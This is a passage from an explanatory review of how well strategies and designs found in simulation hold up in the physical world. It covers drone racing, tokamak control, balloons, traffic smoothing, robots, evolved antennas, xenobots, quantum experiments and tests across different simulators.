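The team tested whether the corrections mattered by comparing Swift with three alternatives that lacked them. One was a policy trained in an idealised simulator, another used domain randomisation, and the third followed a path calculated in advance to be the fastest possible. With idealised physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, all of them completed the track, and the calculated path was the fastest. When the team added realistic sensing errors or more accurate aerodynamics, none of the three alternatives completed a single lap, while Swift slowed down only slightly.

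But these tests took place in simulation. The sensing errors came from the team's model of the real flights. Swift had trained with that model, and the alternatives had not. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was not entirely fair, so they also gave the alternatives the model of sensing errors. All three alternatives improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. The tests are good evidence that a racing policy needs to cope with sensing errors, but they don't show how Swift would have done against the champions without the corrections.

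### Racing outside the laboratory

In April 2025, a drone called MonoRace won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, describes this as the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot at an international racing competition, because Swift had raced in a controlled laboratory.

Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues built the system, described in *MonoRace* (2026), at Delft University of Technology. It had to work with a single camera and a motion sensor, on a drone that the organisers supplied, in a hall without external tracking. Its policy, a small network with three layers of 64 neurons, commanded the motors directly 500 times a second, whereas Swift's policy left a conventional controller to work out the motor commands.

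MonoRace beat three world champions in a row, finishing the first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The published results list no time for MonoRace in the final, or for its opponents in any of the three races. Two of those opponents finished other races in the tournament, neither in less than 19.71 seconds.

Bahnam and colleagues flew six policies on a real drone and also ran each one 100 times in simulation, varying the physical parameters by up to 30%. The real completion times closely matched the simulated averages. The crash rates matched less well, because the simulator didn't include errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates.

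The tournament is better evidence of fast, accurate flying than of a new technique. Commanding the motors directly was the team's design choice rather than a result of training. Bahnam and colleagues suggest that racing drones could one day show human pilots new moves, as chess programs do for chess players.

Drones do not always win. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the human world champion, Minchan Kim, beat a drone from TII Racing at a championship in January 2026. They were tied at four races each, and Kim was ahead in the ninth when the drone clipped a gate and failed to recover. According to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*, TII Racing had the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, and the Delft team was second at 12.832.

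### Blocking and giving way

Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as fast when it was far ahead as when it was behind. Two later projects trained drones to race against each other, and both report tactics that the designers had not specified.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) describes drones that were trained in simulation and rewarded mainly for being ahead. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for commanding fast rotation, but received none for speed or for approaching a gate. The drones still learned to fly fast, and they slowed down after an opponent crashed. In one race between real 32-gram drones, the leader approached a gate on a wide path, forcing its rival to the outside and into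 the gate's frame.

The comparison in this project isolates the effect of competition fairly well, because the main baseline used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. The baseline policy trained alone and received a reward for progress towards the next gate. Its average speed on the real drones differed from its simulated speed by 0.76 metres per second, compared with 0.43 for the competitive policy. On the harder of the two tracks, the competitive policy won two races against the baseline and drew the third. The team ran only three races for each pairing, so the winning margins are uncertain.

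In the real races, the competitive policy also failed against a weaker opponent because that opponent behaved unlike those in training. The opponent, another baseline, transferred badly and lost to every other policy, but it drew all three races with the competitive policy. Its erratic flying made the competitive policy crash, twice when that policy had a clear lead.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for races between four drones. They drew its opponents from its own earlier versions and a fixed set of 20 other policies, some of which ignored other drones. The simulator included a rough model of the air each drone pushes down, which can disturb drones below it. The policy learned to block opponents and to give way when overtaking was unsafe.

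The team then raced it against Schaepper, by now a five-time Swiss champion. A race ended for any drone that crashed, so the average share of the course completed measures how well each competitor avoided collisions:

| Type of race | Learned policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 100% | 100% |
| One learned drone against Schaepper | 100% | 53% |
| Three learned drones against Schaepper | 92% | 58% |

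Schaepper usually trailed, and he took increasing risks to catch up. External cameras gave the learned drones the position and velocity of every competitor, while he had only the view from his own drone. The human results come from just five races against one drone and four races against three drones.

Geles and colleagues report that their training method reduces collisions by 50% compared with training each drone alone, but they measured this in simulation, where policies trained alone collided at the first gate in 85% of four-drone races. The physical races compare the new policy with a human pilot, so they don't show how much giving way helped. Blocking and giving way are also ordinary racing tactics, so the drones in both projects only rediscovered them.

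### Two plasmas in one vessel

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose their electrons. Engineers control the plasma by changing the voltages of the magnetic coils around it. They have traditionally designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, then adjusted them to work together.

In 2022, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Their paper, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, describes a policy that reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it in a simulator that computes how the plasma and the coil currents affect each other. They discouraged the policy from relying on conditions the simulator was known to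 model badly by ending or penalising simulated runs that entered them.

The policy ran on the real tokamak without retraining and produced several known plasma shapes. It also kept two separate plasmas, which the team called "droplets", in the vessel together for the full 200 milliseconds of the test while increasing the current in each. The reward for this experiment specified where the droplets should stay and how their currents should rise, but not their shapes, so the policy had to learn how to change the shapes to keep both plasmas stable.

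The idea of making two plasmas came from the researchers, and training in the simulator produced a way to hold them. Nobody ran a conventional controller on the same task for comparison. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably stabilise droplets too, but only after a great deal of work on new estimates, coil programmes and settings. The result is strong evidence that simulation can produce a working controller for an unusual plasma, but it doesn't show that the controller does anything conventional methods can't.

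In 2023, Brendan Tracey and colleagues reported that changes to training improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time to a third or less. They also tested the new controllers on TCV. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to avoid an instability in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, but they trained the policy in a model learned from past experiments.

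### Balloons over the Pacific

The clearest comparison with an older controller comes from balloons that Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, flew in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A Loon balloon could steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing in a useful direction, and it relied on forecasts that were often wrong.

In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), Marc Bellemare, Salvatore Candido and colleagues trained a policy to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. Their simulator added random variations to reconstructions of past winds so that the policy would train on many plausible wind conditions. Every few minutes, the policy chose whether the balloon should rise, descend or stay at its altitude.

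For 39 days, balloons flew over the Pacific using either the learned policy or Loon's existing hand-designed algorithm. Balloons with the learned policy spent 79% of their time within range, compared with 72% for the others, and used less power to change altitude. Both groups flew in the same region and season, so weather probably doesn't explain the difference.

It is hard to say exactly what the balloon policy discovered. Both controllers steered by moving between winds, and the policy did better because it chose among them better. Swift's tighter turn is visible in a plot of a single lap, but the balloons' improvement appears only as an average over thousands of decisions. The strategy is new in that the policy makes different choices and gets better results, but an engineer could not easily write it down and reuse it.

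### One hundred cars on a highway

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly too hard can start a wave of braking that spreads through the cars behind. An automated car can weaken the wave by leaving a larger gap and changing speed more gradually. Raphael Stern and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in 2018, where one car with a controller designed by people smoothed the flow of about 20 human drivers on a circular track.

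In November 2022, a group of universities and companies called the CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 cars in the morning rush hour. Kathy Jang, Nathan Lichtlé, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues trained controllers for the trial in a simulator that replayed journeys recorded on the same highway, with simulated cars following the recorded one. The reward favoured low fuel use, smooth driving and keeping the gap to the car in front within limits.

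The cars ran safely in real traffic, but their effect on other drivers was hard to measure. Traffic changes from day to day with demand, weather and accidents, and the researchers could not observe the same morning without their cars. Using overhead cameras and a model of fuel consumption, they found that drivers closer behind the controlled cars appeared to use less fuel. This correlation fits the simulations, but the controlled cars may not have caused it. For example, they may have been in stretches of traffic that were already moving differently.

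The physical comparison is therefore much weaker than the one for the balloons, even though the trial used far more machines. Wave smoothing was also already known, so the training did not discover it, but usefully adapted it to a real highway and to the sensors of ordinary cars.

### Robots that run and play racket sports

Many recent humanoid robots dance, run or fight convincingly because their policies learned to copy recordings of people. The policies learn balance and timing in simulation, but the technique comes from the recordings. Policies given only a task and no recordings to copy are more likely to find a new way to move.

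One of the best-documented examples from 2025 is Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. A. J. Miller and colleagues at the RAI Institute trained it to run at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of its standard controller. Its gait resembles a trot, except that all four feet leave the ground between steps. Farbod Farshidian, one of the researchers, called this a discovered behaviour because the team had asked for speed and had not told the robot to run. He also pointed out that the gait isn't much like a dog's, and that a robot with motors instead of muscles has no reason to move like one.

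The gait was new for Spot, but other four-legged robots had already used trots with an airborne phase. Spot's standard controller is part of a commercial product, and its makers had reasons to prefer reliability over speed. A conventional controller tuned to run as fast as possible would be a fairer baseline for the speed comparison.

Yuntao Ma and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to play badminton. They measured how the robot's movement affected its camera's errors and added these errors to the simulator. The policy then learned to tilt the robot's body to keep the shuttlecock in view for longer, although the researchers had not specified this behavior. Human players also watch the shuttlecock, but tilting the whole body to do so suits a robot whose camera is fixed to its body. The robot sustained rallies of up to ten shots with people.

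The competitive evidence is better for the serves of Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace, which won more direct points than the elite players' serves. But people supplied the toss and helped choose the serves, so the technique did not come entirely from simulation. The matches also don't show whether the serves won points because the strokes were good or because a robot's serve is hard to read. Comparing these strokes with copies of human serves on the same robot would separate the two explanations.

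### The high jump and the nut

A simulation can also produce a technique that people already use, so it is known to work in the real world. In *Discovering Diverse Athletic Jumping Strategies* (2021), Zhiqi Yin, Zeshi Yang and colleagues trained simulated athletes to clear a bar. They searched for take-off speeds, directions and rotations that led to different kinds of jump. The training used no recordings of high jumps, although a model trained on recorded human poses kept the movements natural.

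The search found the Fosbury flop, in which the athlete goes over the bar backwards and head first. Arching the back lets each part of the body pass over the bar in turn, while the athlete's centre of mass can pass underneath it. Dick Fosbury won Olympic gold with the technique in 1968, and it has since become standard. The search also found older techniques such as the straddle, in which the athlete crosses the bar face down.

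Human athletes have used the flop successfully for decades, so it was new only to the simulated ones. Its rediscovery shows that this kind of search can find a technique that human athletes took many years to adopt, and that the simulator was accurate enough to reward it. It is weaker evidence that an unfamiliar jump found by the same search would work, because that jump might depend on joint strength or timing that real athletes don't have.

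AlphaNIST is almost the opposite case, with techniques that may be new but have no physical confirmation. Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, trained a simulated robot arm with a two-finger gripper on a standard board of 20 assembly tasks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tasks include inserting pegs, fitting gears and threading nuts, and some parts are only 4 millimetres wide. Training works as follows:

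1. Choose a task and a starting position from a stored collection. The part may be loose on the table, already in the gripper or almost in place.
2. Let the policy control the arm, based on the arm's own state and on points that describe the surfaces of the part, the board and the robot.
3. Give a reward of 1 if the part comes within a millimetre of its final position, and nothing for partial progress. Subtract a small penalty for large commands, fast joints and high forces.
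4. Update the success rate for that starting position, and practise more often from positions where the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The chance of choosing a starting position again is proportional to a small constant plus √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the recent success rate from that position. Without the constant, a position that the policy solves half the time would be chosen about five times as often as one it solves 99% of the time.

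A single policy reached 98.2% success across all 20 tasks during training, while 20 separate policies averaged 81.4% and used 39 times as much computing. Adding rewards for reaching towards the part and aligning it reduced the single policy's success to 17.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rewards favoured different partial solutions for different shapes.

The trained policy handles parts in ways nobody specified. According to the *AlphaNIST* project page, it puts down a peg held by the middle and picks it up again near one end, which leaves more of the peg free to go into the hole. It turns a small M4 nut by tapping one side with a fingertip, and moves the gripper around a larger M16 nut to turn it in stages. In a version with several parts, the policy brought a distant USB connector closer, assembled a rod, then returned to insert the connector.

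These techniques are probably not new to people, who often regrasp objects and flick nuts around bolts, but they may be new to industrial robots. *Factory* (2022), an earlier project on simulated assembly, divided nut threading into separate policies for picking, placing and screwing, and noted that a real robot might do the screwing with a nut-driver and a flexible or suction attachment. Tapping the nut would need no special tool.

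But neither the project page nor the paper reports a physical trial. Zhang and colleagues state that "all results are in simulation" and plan to test the policy on a real board. The simulated arm had the same speed and force limits as the real one, which rules out strategies that need a faster or stronger robot. The researchers acknowledge that matching these limits doesn't show whether the policy can cope with delays, misjudged positions or errors in the contact model.

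The peg technique seems more likely to work on a physical robot than the nut technique. The need to regrasp comes mainly from the peg's shape, because fingers around its middle would obstruct insertion in any accurate model. A one-sided tap pushes the nut sideways as well as turning it, so whether the tap works depends on how the threads slide, tilt and jam. If the simulated threads have too little friction, each tap will turn the nut further in simulation than in reality.

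The definition of success may also make threading look easier than it is. A standard M4 nut moves 0.7 millimetres along the bolt with each turn. If the one-millimetre tolerance applies along the bolt, the simulator can count a nut as assembled when still more than a full turn from its final position. That would be an objective loophole rather than an exploit, and a physical trial would need to check that the nut is tight.

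### How much of the discovery came from simulation?

For most of the strategies that worked on physical systems, real data had already shaped the simulator. The balloons trained in reconstructed winds, and the highway cars trained behind recorded traffic. Miller and colleagues adjusted Spot's simulator until its movements matched measurements from the robot. Swift relied on more real data than the 50 seconds of recorded flight. Kaufmann and colleagues had also used real flights to fit the simulator's aerodynamics, battery and low-level controller, and some of the aerodynamic data came from the race track. They compare this to the human pilots' week of practice.

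Swift's strategy came from search in simulation, although real flight recordings were used to correct the simulator. The recordings showed where the drone's sensors drifted and how its motion differed from the model. They covered only the flights of one policy, which had itself learned in simulation, and contained no faster lap for Swift to copy. With these corrections, the search evaluated millions of movements that nobody had flown.

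An informative test would compare the strategy before and after the correction. If the uncorrected policy already takes the tighter turns but can't fly them reliably, the strategy came from simulation and the real data made it usable. If the tighter turns appear only after the correction, the real data helped determine the strategy. Swift's history gives some support to the first possibility. The policy trained before the final corrections completed the real track when external cameras supplied its position, though this doesn't show that it already took the same line as the finished version.

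Real trials can also help researchers choose between strategies. During the Abu Dhabi competition, Bahnam and colleagues trained several MonoRace policies with different rewards and amounts of randomisation, flew them on the track and used the fastest against the human pilots. That policy had trained with some of the narrowest randomisation ranges, including only 15% variation in propeller strength, compared with 40 to 50% for the others. Its rewards and starting positions also differed, so the narrower ranges may not be the reason for its speed. Still, the team could risk a less cautious policy because real flights would show whether it worked.

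## Have designs evolved in simulation worked once built?

A search in a simulator can also produce an object, such as an antenna, a robot's body or an arrangement of crystals and mirrors. A policy with sensors can correct for some of the simulator's mistakes as it runs, as Ace did when a ball clipped the net, but a finished antenna has a fixed shape. However, engineers can measure an antenna in every direction for as long as they like, while the evidence about a racing drone may come from a handful of short races.

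### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006, NASA launched the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission to study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Artificial evolution produced the shape of one of their antennas. The antenna's developers, Linden, Hornby and colleagues, describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The antenna had to fit in a cylinder 15 centimetres high and 15 centimetres wide. At angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna spreading the same power evenly in all directions (a gain of 0 decibels). It could reflect only about 0.8% of the power at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency.

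Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, explain how they evolved the first version. Each candidate was a small program that drew one arm of the antenna, using commands to add a wire or turn in a new direction. The computer added three copies of the arm, each turned a further 90 degrees, and simulated the result in NEC4, a program that calculates the radio waves that a wire structure gives off. The search then tried to minimise a score:

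score = reflection × shortfall × weak spots

The reflection term grows when the antenna reflects too much power. The shortfall term is 1 plus 0.1 per decibel by which the gain falls below 0.5, summed over directions five degrees apart. The last term is 1 plus 0.1 for each direction in which the gain is below about 0.

Setting the target at 0.5 decibels instead of 0 left a margin of about 12% in power for simulation errors. Lohn and colleagues also simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This is stricter than ordinary domain randomisation, which uses the average. But they treated the satellite as an infinite flat sheet of metal, because simulating all of it would have taken too long. They later checked the best designs on a sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

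In a test chamber with walls that absorb radio waves, the antenna had the required gain but reflected slightly more power than allowed. Lohn and colleagues blamed the excess reflection on the test equipment and expected to fix the problem.

NASA then moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the antenna also needed some signal along its axis. The signals from four identical arms cancel in that direction, so the team switched to a single arm, changed how designs were scored and ran the search again. Within a month they had a new prototype, which passed its chamber tests, and the design flew on the mission.

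A contractor had designed a more conventional antenna with four wires wound into a helix. On a model of the satellite, Linden and colleagues measured an efficiency of 38% with two helical antennas, 80% with one of each kind and 93% with two evolved ones. These results are an imperfect comparison of evolution with human engineering, because the contractor had aimed for an optional signal pattern that the mission's managers also accepted. The helical antenna did not strictly meet the original requirements.

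The evolved antenna that flew looks like a badly bent paper clip. Engineers usually start from a familiar type of antenna and adjust its dimensions, and software that improves a design step by step needs a starting point close to the answer. The evolutionary search did not need a familiar type or a close starting point, although people did choose the wire construction and the number of arms. Lohn and colleagues thought experts would probably not have produced the shape of their first version.

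The same group later evolved an antenna for a communications satellite and checked it in a second, more accurate simulator before building it. The built antenna's measured performance largely matched the simulation.

### Robots from a 3D printer

Sims's virtual creatures were never built. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Lipson and Pollack evolved the bodies and controllers of simple robots, then built three of them. The robots consisted of bars, motors that changed the length of some bars, and a small neural network. They had no sensors, so they could not react if something went wrong.

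The search started with 200 empty designs and typically ran for 300 to 600 generations. It scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its network. The simulator modelled the robot as balanced at every moment, which ruled out jumping but made the movements easier to reproduce. A 3D printer then made each body in one piece, joints included, and people snapped in the motors.

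The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so Lipson and Pollack scaled up the real distances to compare them:

| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance once built |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

Of the three robots, the slowest in simulation was the fastest in reality. The other two travelled 62% and 73% less far than in simulation, mainly because their limbs slipped on a surface whose friction the simulator had modelled unrealistically. Lipson and Pollack emphasise that all three moved by the same mechanism as in simulation. The search therefore found three working ways to crawl, but its scores poorly predicted which would work best.

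### Machines made of frog cells

Xenobots are tiny machines made from the cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, evolved their shapes in a simulator that represented tissue as small elastic cubes. A cube could be passive, like skin, or contract rhythmically, like heart muscle. Each of the grid's 448 positions could hold skin, muscle or nothing, which allowed 3⁴⁴⁸ arrangements, or about 10²¹³.

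The team ran the search 100 times and kept the best design from each run. The first round produced fast designs that nobody could build successfully. In simulation, they bounded over dry land and spent 47% of each cycle in the air, whereas the real organisms always kept part of their underside on the dish. According to the patent application *Engineered Multicellular Organisms* (2023), the fastest designs were also made entirely of muscle and relied on precisely timed contractions.

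Kriegman and colleagues then added buoyancy and drag to the simulator and gave each muscle cube a random timing. Designs from the second round touched the ground 93% of the time. The team chose which of these to build in three steps:

1. Rank the 100 designs by how well they still moved after further random changes to the timing of their muscles.
2. Reject any with gaps narrower than 100 micrometres, because living tissue would close them.
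3. Reject any that were more than half muscle, to leave room for other kinds of cell and reduce the energy they needed.

The team built six copies of the most robust design that passed. They shaped the tissue with a surgeon's tools and a fine hot wire, and blocked the growth of cilia, the tiny beating hairs that would otherwise have moved the organisms. In 27 ten-minute trials, the organisms moved in the direction the simulator had predicted. When the team turned them upside down, they travelled much less far, as the simulated design did. This is good evidence that the shape caused the movement, since the cells were the same either way up.

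In some ways, the living xenobots matched their simulated designs better than the simulator gave reason to expect. The simulator treated the timing of the heart cells as random, but the real cells coordinated their contractions, which helped the xenobots move. Groups of xenobots also gathered loose particles, and pairs sometimes collided and circled each other, as they had in simulation. Other results were seen only in simulation. One simulated design carried an object in a pouch, but the team only built a body with a similar hole through it, without muscle.

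A second project used cilia instead of muscle. In the laboratory, balls of about 3,000 frog cells pushed loose stem cells into piles, and some piles grew into new balls that could do the same. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, used simulation to look for a parent shape that would keep this going for longer. They scored each shape as follows:

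score = completed generations + (largest final pile ÷ pile size needed for offspring)

In 49 runs, the search often produced a C-shape with a narrow mouth that collected loose cells. The team built it and compared it with ordinary balls. Four of the five trials with balls lasted one generation, and the fifth lasted two. The three trials with C-shapes lasted two, three and four generations, and a fungal infection ended the shortest one early. A higher density of loose cells does not explain the C-shapes' advantage, because the density was highest in the one trial where balls reached two generations.

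Eight trials is a small sample, but the difference is in the direction the simulator predicted, and the C-shapes also produced larger offspring. The unoptimised balls could already replicate, so the simulation contributed only the shape. Kriegman and colleagues have tested only in simulation whether replicating xenobots could also assemble electrical circuits as they moved.

### Experiments with entangled photons

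Physicists have also used search to design experiments. Melvin, a program introduced in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015), arranges standard optical parts on a virtual table and calculates what they do to light. It does this by applying the rules of quantum mechanics as algebra, without time steps or a contact model.

One target was an entangled state of three photons, each with three possible values. If one photon is measured to have the third value, for example, the other two will have it as well. Physicists had made such states with two values per particle, but Erhard, Malik and colleagues (2017) report in *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* that their attempts to extend those methods had failed.

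Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, describe the search:

1. Start with two crystals that each produce a pair of entangled photons.
2. Add parts at random from a toolbox of devices such as beam splitters, holograms and prisms.
3. Discard the arrangement if light from the two crystals never mixes, since it could not produce the target.
4. Calculate the final state and compare it with the target, accepting any state that simple adjustments could turn into it.
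5. Simplify a successful arrangement and add it to the toolbox as a new part.

Choosing each of 15 parts from 120 options gives about 10³¹ arrangements, but Melvin found one for this state in about five hours on a single processor core.

Each crystal can produce its pair of photons in three ways, which gives nine combinations. The target needs only three of them, so the design removes the other six. A device that sorts photons by their twist removes four, another part of the set-up removes one, and interference between two photons removes the last.

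In theory the result is perfect, but in the laboratory Erhard and colleagues found that the interference suppressed the sixth combination by only 83%, because the photons were not completely identical. The crystals also produced the three wanted combinations in unequal amounts. After 378 hours and 1,652 detections of four photons at once, the fidelity, which measures how closely the real state matches the ideal one, was 75.2%, with an uncertainty of 2.9 points. No state with a simpler kind of entanglement could exceed 66.7%, which is about three standard deviations lower, so the experiment confirmed that the design worked.

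Another group, led by Peng Xue, had a program add adjustable blocks of optical parts until the simulated result was close enough to the target. According to Krenn and colleagues, the program took 30 minutes on a laptop to design a set-up for a form of quantum cloning, which reached an average fidelity above 98% when the group built it. Both designs relied on the same well-tested theory, so the gap between 75% and 98% probably comes from a difference in how hard the two experiments were.

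One of Melvin's results looked like a simulator error but was genuine, unlike the suspiciously good scores of Feldt's evolved brakes. The two crystals each produced photons entangled in three dimensions, which suggested a limit of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but one arrangement reached ten. It used a technique that Zou, Wang and Mandel had pioneered in 1991. Melvin's designers did not know about the technique and had not put it in the toolbox. They later developed it into a general method for producing entanglement.

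Other designs had not yet been built in a laboratory when Krenn and colleagues wrote their review. For example, a genetic algorithm called Tachikoma had found set-ups that, in calculations, more than doubled the precision of the best practical light state known for a certain measurement.

### An underwater glider

In 2025, Peter Yichen Chen, Niklas Hagemann and colleagues at MIT used a neural network trained on simulated water flow to search for new shapes for underwater gliders, which travel long distances by sinking and rising on wings. They 3D-printed two of them, one with two wings and one with four. Wind tunnel tests showed that the predicted ratio of lift to drag for the two-winged shape was about 5% too high on average. In a pool, both shapes had a higher ratio than a conventional torpedo-shaped glider.

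The optimiser's curse would lead us to expect an overestimate, but we can't tell from a single shape whether selection caused it or the simulator slightly overestimated every shape's performance.

### Does it help to know the equations?

The antennas and the quantum experiments suggest that evolved designs work best where physicists know the equations well. In both fields, most of the remaining discrepancies came from equipment and construction, and researchers could usually identify the part responsible.

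But Lipson and Pollack's robots don't fit this explanation. The laws of mechanics are at least as well established as those of electromagnetism, yet the same simulator was almost exactly right about one robot and wrong by a factor of more than three about another. The difference was that two of the robots depended on how their limbs gripped the floor, which the simulator modelled badly. The glider is a similar case. The equations for flowing water are well known, but solving them in full detail takes too much computation, so the simulation's accuracy depended on its approximations.

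Xenobots are the opposite case, because the chosen design moved in the predicted direction even though nobody has exact equations for living tissue. One reason is that the team had removed designs that needed precise timing, which they could not reproduce in real cells. Another is that predicting a direction is easier than predicting a distance to the nearest millimetre or a signal at every angle. Whether a design works once built therefore depends less on the field than on whether the design relies on something the simulator gets wrong, and on how exact the prediction has to be.

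These cases also don't show how often simulated designs work once built. Kriegman and colleagues chose one design out of 100 for their main test of movement because it seemed especially likely to work, and Lipson and Pollack built three of their best performers. To measure the success rate, a team would have to build a random sample of its designs, including some that its filters had rejected.

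## Does agreement between different simulators show that a discovery is real?

Physical trials are slow and can damage a robot, so researchers often test a new policy in a second simulator first, which they call sim-to-sim transfer. A policy that relies on one simulator's errors should fail in another that has different errors. But simulators share many errors, and a policy that relies on a shared one can pass the test.

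### A ladder of tests

These tests can be ordered by how much of the simulation they change. In the first, a team changes only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

| What the team changes | Errors this can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | A lucky training run | Every error in the simulator |
| Time step | Numerical errors, such as the false energy of Sims's swimmers | Wrong equations and most bugs |
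| Physics engine | Bugs and contact rules found in only one engine | Equations and settings that both engines use |
| Modelling assumptions | Simplified physics, unrealistic sensing and missing situations | Anything the new simulator also leaves out |

Some flaws show up only under a particular kind of check. Switching to MuJoCo exposed a PhysX error that sent cans flying out of baskets, and a smaller time step would not have exposed it. Switching engines would probably not have exposed box surfing in hide-and-seek, because the faulty movement command was part of the task rather than the engine.

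To test whether a result depends on the simulator's time step, a team can run the trained policy at the original step, then at half and a quarter of it, without changing how often the policy acts. Suppose a robot covers 10.8 metres, then 10.4, then 10.2. The second change is half the first, which suggests that the distance is approaching 10 metres and that most of it is not a numerical error. If the robot falls at the smaller steps, its gait depended on the larger one. The team should compare averages over many runs, because tiny differences at each contact can make two accurate simulations of the same run diverge.

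### A smoother walk in one run

In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) show why a team should start by repeating the training with new seeds. They wanted a simulated humanoid to walk more smoothly, which they measured by the acceleration of its joints. Their method checks the training records at intervals and adjusts the penalties when progress stalls, for example by raising the penalty for fast joint movements. In one long run in MuJoCo, it reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an existing method, Prompt2Policy. When the team trained both methods from scratch with three seeds, the reduction was only 7.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45).

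The team also tried the method with the same robot body and task in IsaacLab, which uses a different physics engine. The reduction there was 1.0% to 2.2% and never significant, even after they multiplied the smoothness term by 50 or 60 to restore its influence on training.

The smoother walk was already doubtful in MuJoCo, so we can't conclude from the IsaacLab result that it depended on the engine. Over three seeds in MuJoCo, the method produced 26 to 32% less joint acceleration than three other methods, and the differences were significant, but the robot also fell sooner than it did with any of the three.

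MuJoCo normally covers each 0.015 seconds in five smaller steps. Fu and colleagues then retrained policies with a single step of a sixtieth of a second, and joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. The 59.5% reduction in the long run was only about a two-and-a-half-fold change, so the time step affected joint acceleration more than the method did. The team attributes the rise to brief spikes of force at contact, which the smaller steps had averaged out.

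They suggest that differences in time-stepping largely explain why the benefit did not carry over to IsaacLab. This is only a partial explanation, because if a coarser step raised both methods' scores by the same factor, the percentage difference between them would stay the same. The experiment does show that raw smoothness scores from different simulators can't be compared, so both methods have to run in both simulators.

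A failure in a new simulator can also come from how the team set up the task. Fu and colleagues moved their method to a simulated Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, and kept a rule that rewarded the robot for holding its body above 1.1 metres. The G1's body is at 0.79 metres when it stands, so the robot could never earn the reward and lost points at every step. Correcting the rule made training work, but the gain in smoothness was still not significant.

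### Four engines and three policies

In a larger comparison, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained humanoid policies to follow 14 set movements, including a forward jump. They used three simulators for training (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis) and kept MuJoCo for testing. An attempt failed if the robot's body was ever more than half a metre, on average, from where it should have been. The success rates of policies trained in a single simulator were:

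| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

The policies almost always succeeded in the simulator that trained them, but their success rate averaged only 30% across nine tests in other simulators. Results differed even between IsaacGym and IsaacSim, which both come from Nvidia and use versions of PhysX. Near-perfect success in one simulator was therefore poor evidence that a policy would succeed in another, let alone on a robot.

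These failures came from the fine control that kept the robot balanced and on course, which depended on the simulator. The movements themselves were not necessarily artefacts, since the researchers had chosen them in advance and people can jump forward. A sound technique can therefore fail a test in another engine because the policy that performs it is fragile.

Lei and colleagues proposed training one policy in several engines at once, so that it could not depend on the details of any of them. The policy trained in three engines succeeded 56.4% of the time in MuJoCo. The team emphasises that this is 52.8 percentage points better than the policy trained only in IsaacSim, but it is only 6.4 points better than the policy trained only in IsaacGym.

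Adding an engine did not always help. A policy trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded 10.0% of the time in MuJoCo, slightly less often than one trained in Genesis alone, so much of the benefit of using three engines may have come from including IsaacGym. The three-engine policy succeeded at least 93% of the time in IsaacGym and IsaacSim but failed more than 40% of the time in MuJoCo.

The team also compared training in three engines with randomising the parameters of one. On a single movement, policies trained with randomisation in IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, while the three-engine policy always succeeded. A policy trained in two engines without randomisation also succeeded only 10% of the time. This suggests that the third engine mattered, but we can't tell from one movement how often it would matter.

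Lei and colleagues ran policies trained in several engines on a real Unitree G1 and report that all of them worked without retraining. They give no success rate and did not run a policy trained in a single engine for comparison. These policies had also been trained with randomised parameters. The trial shows that such policies can work on a real robot, but not that training in several engines is why they worked.

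### When does a mixture of simulators help?

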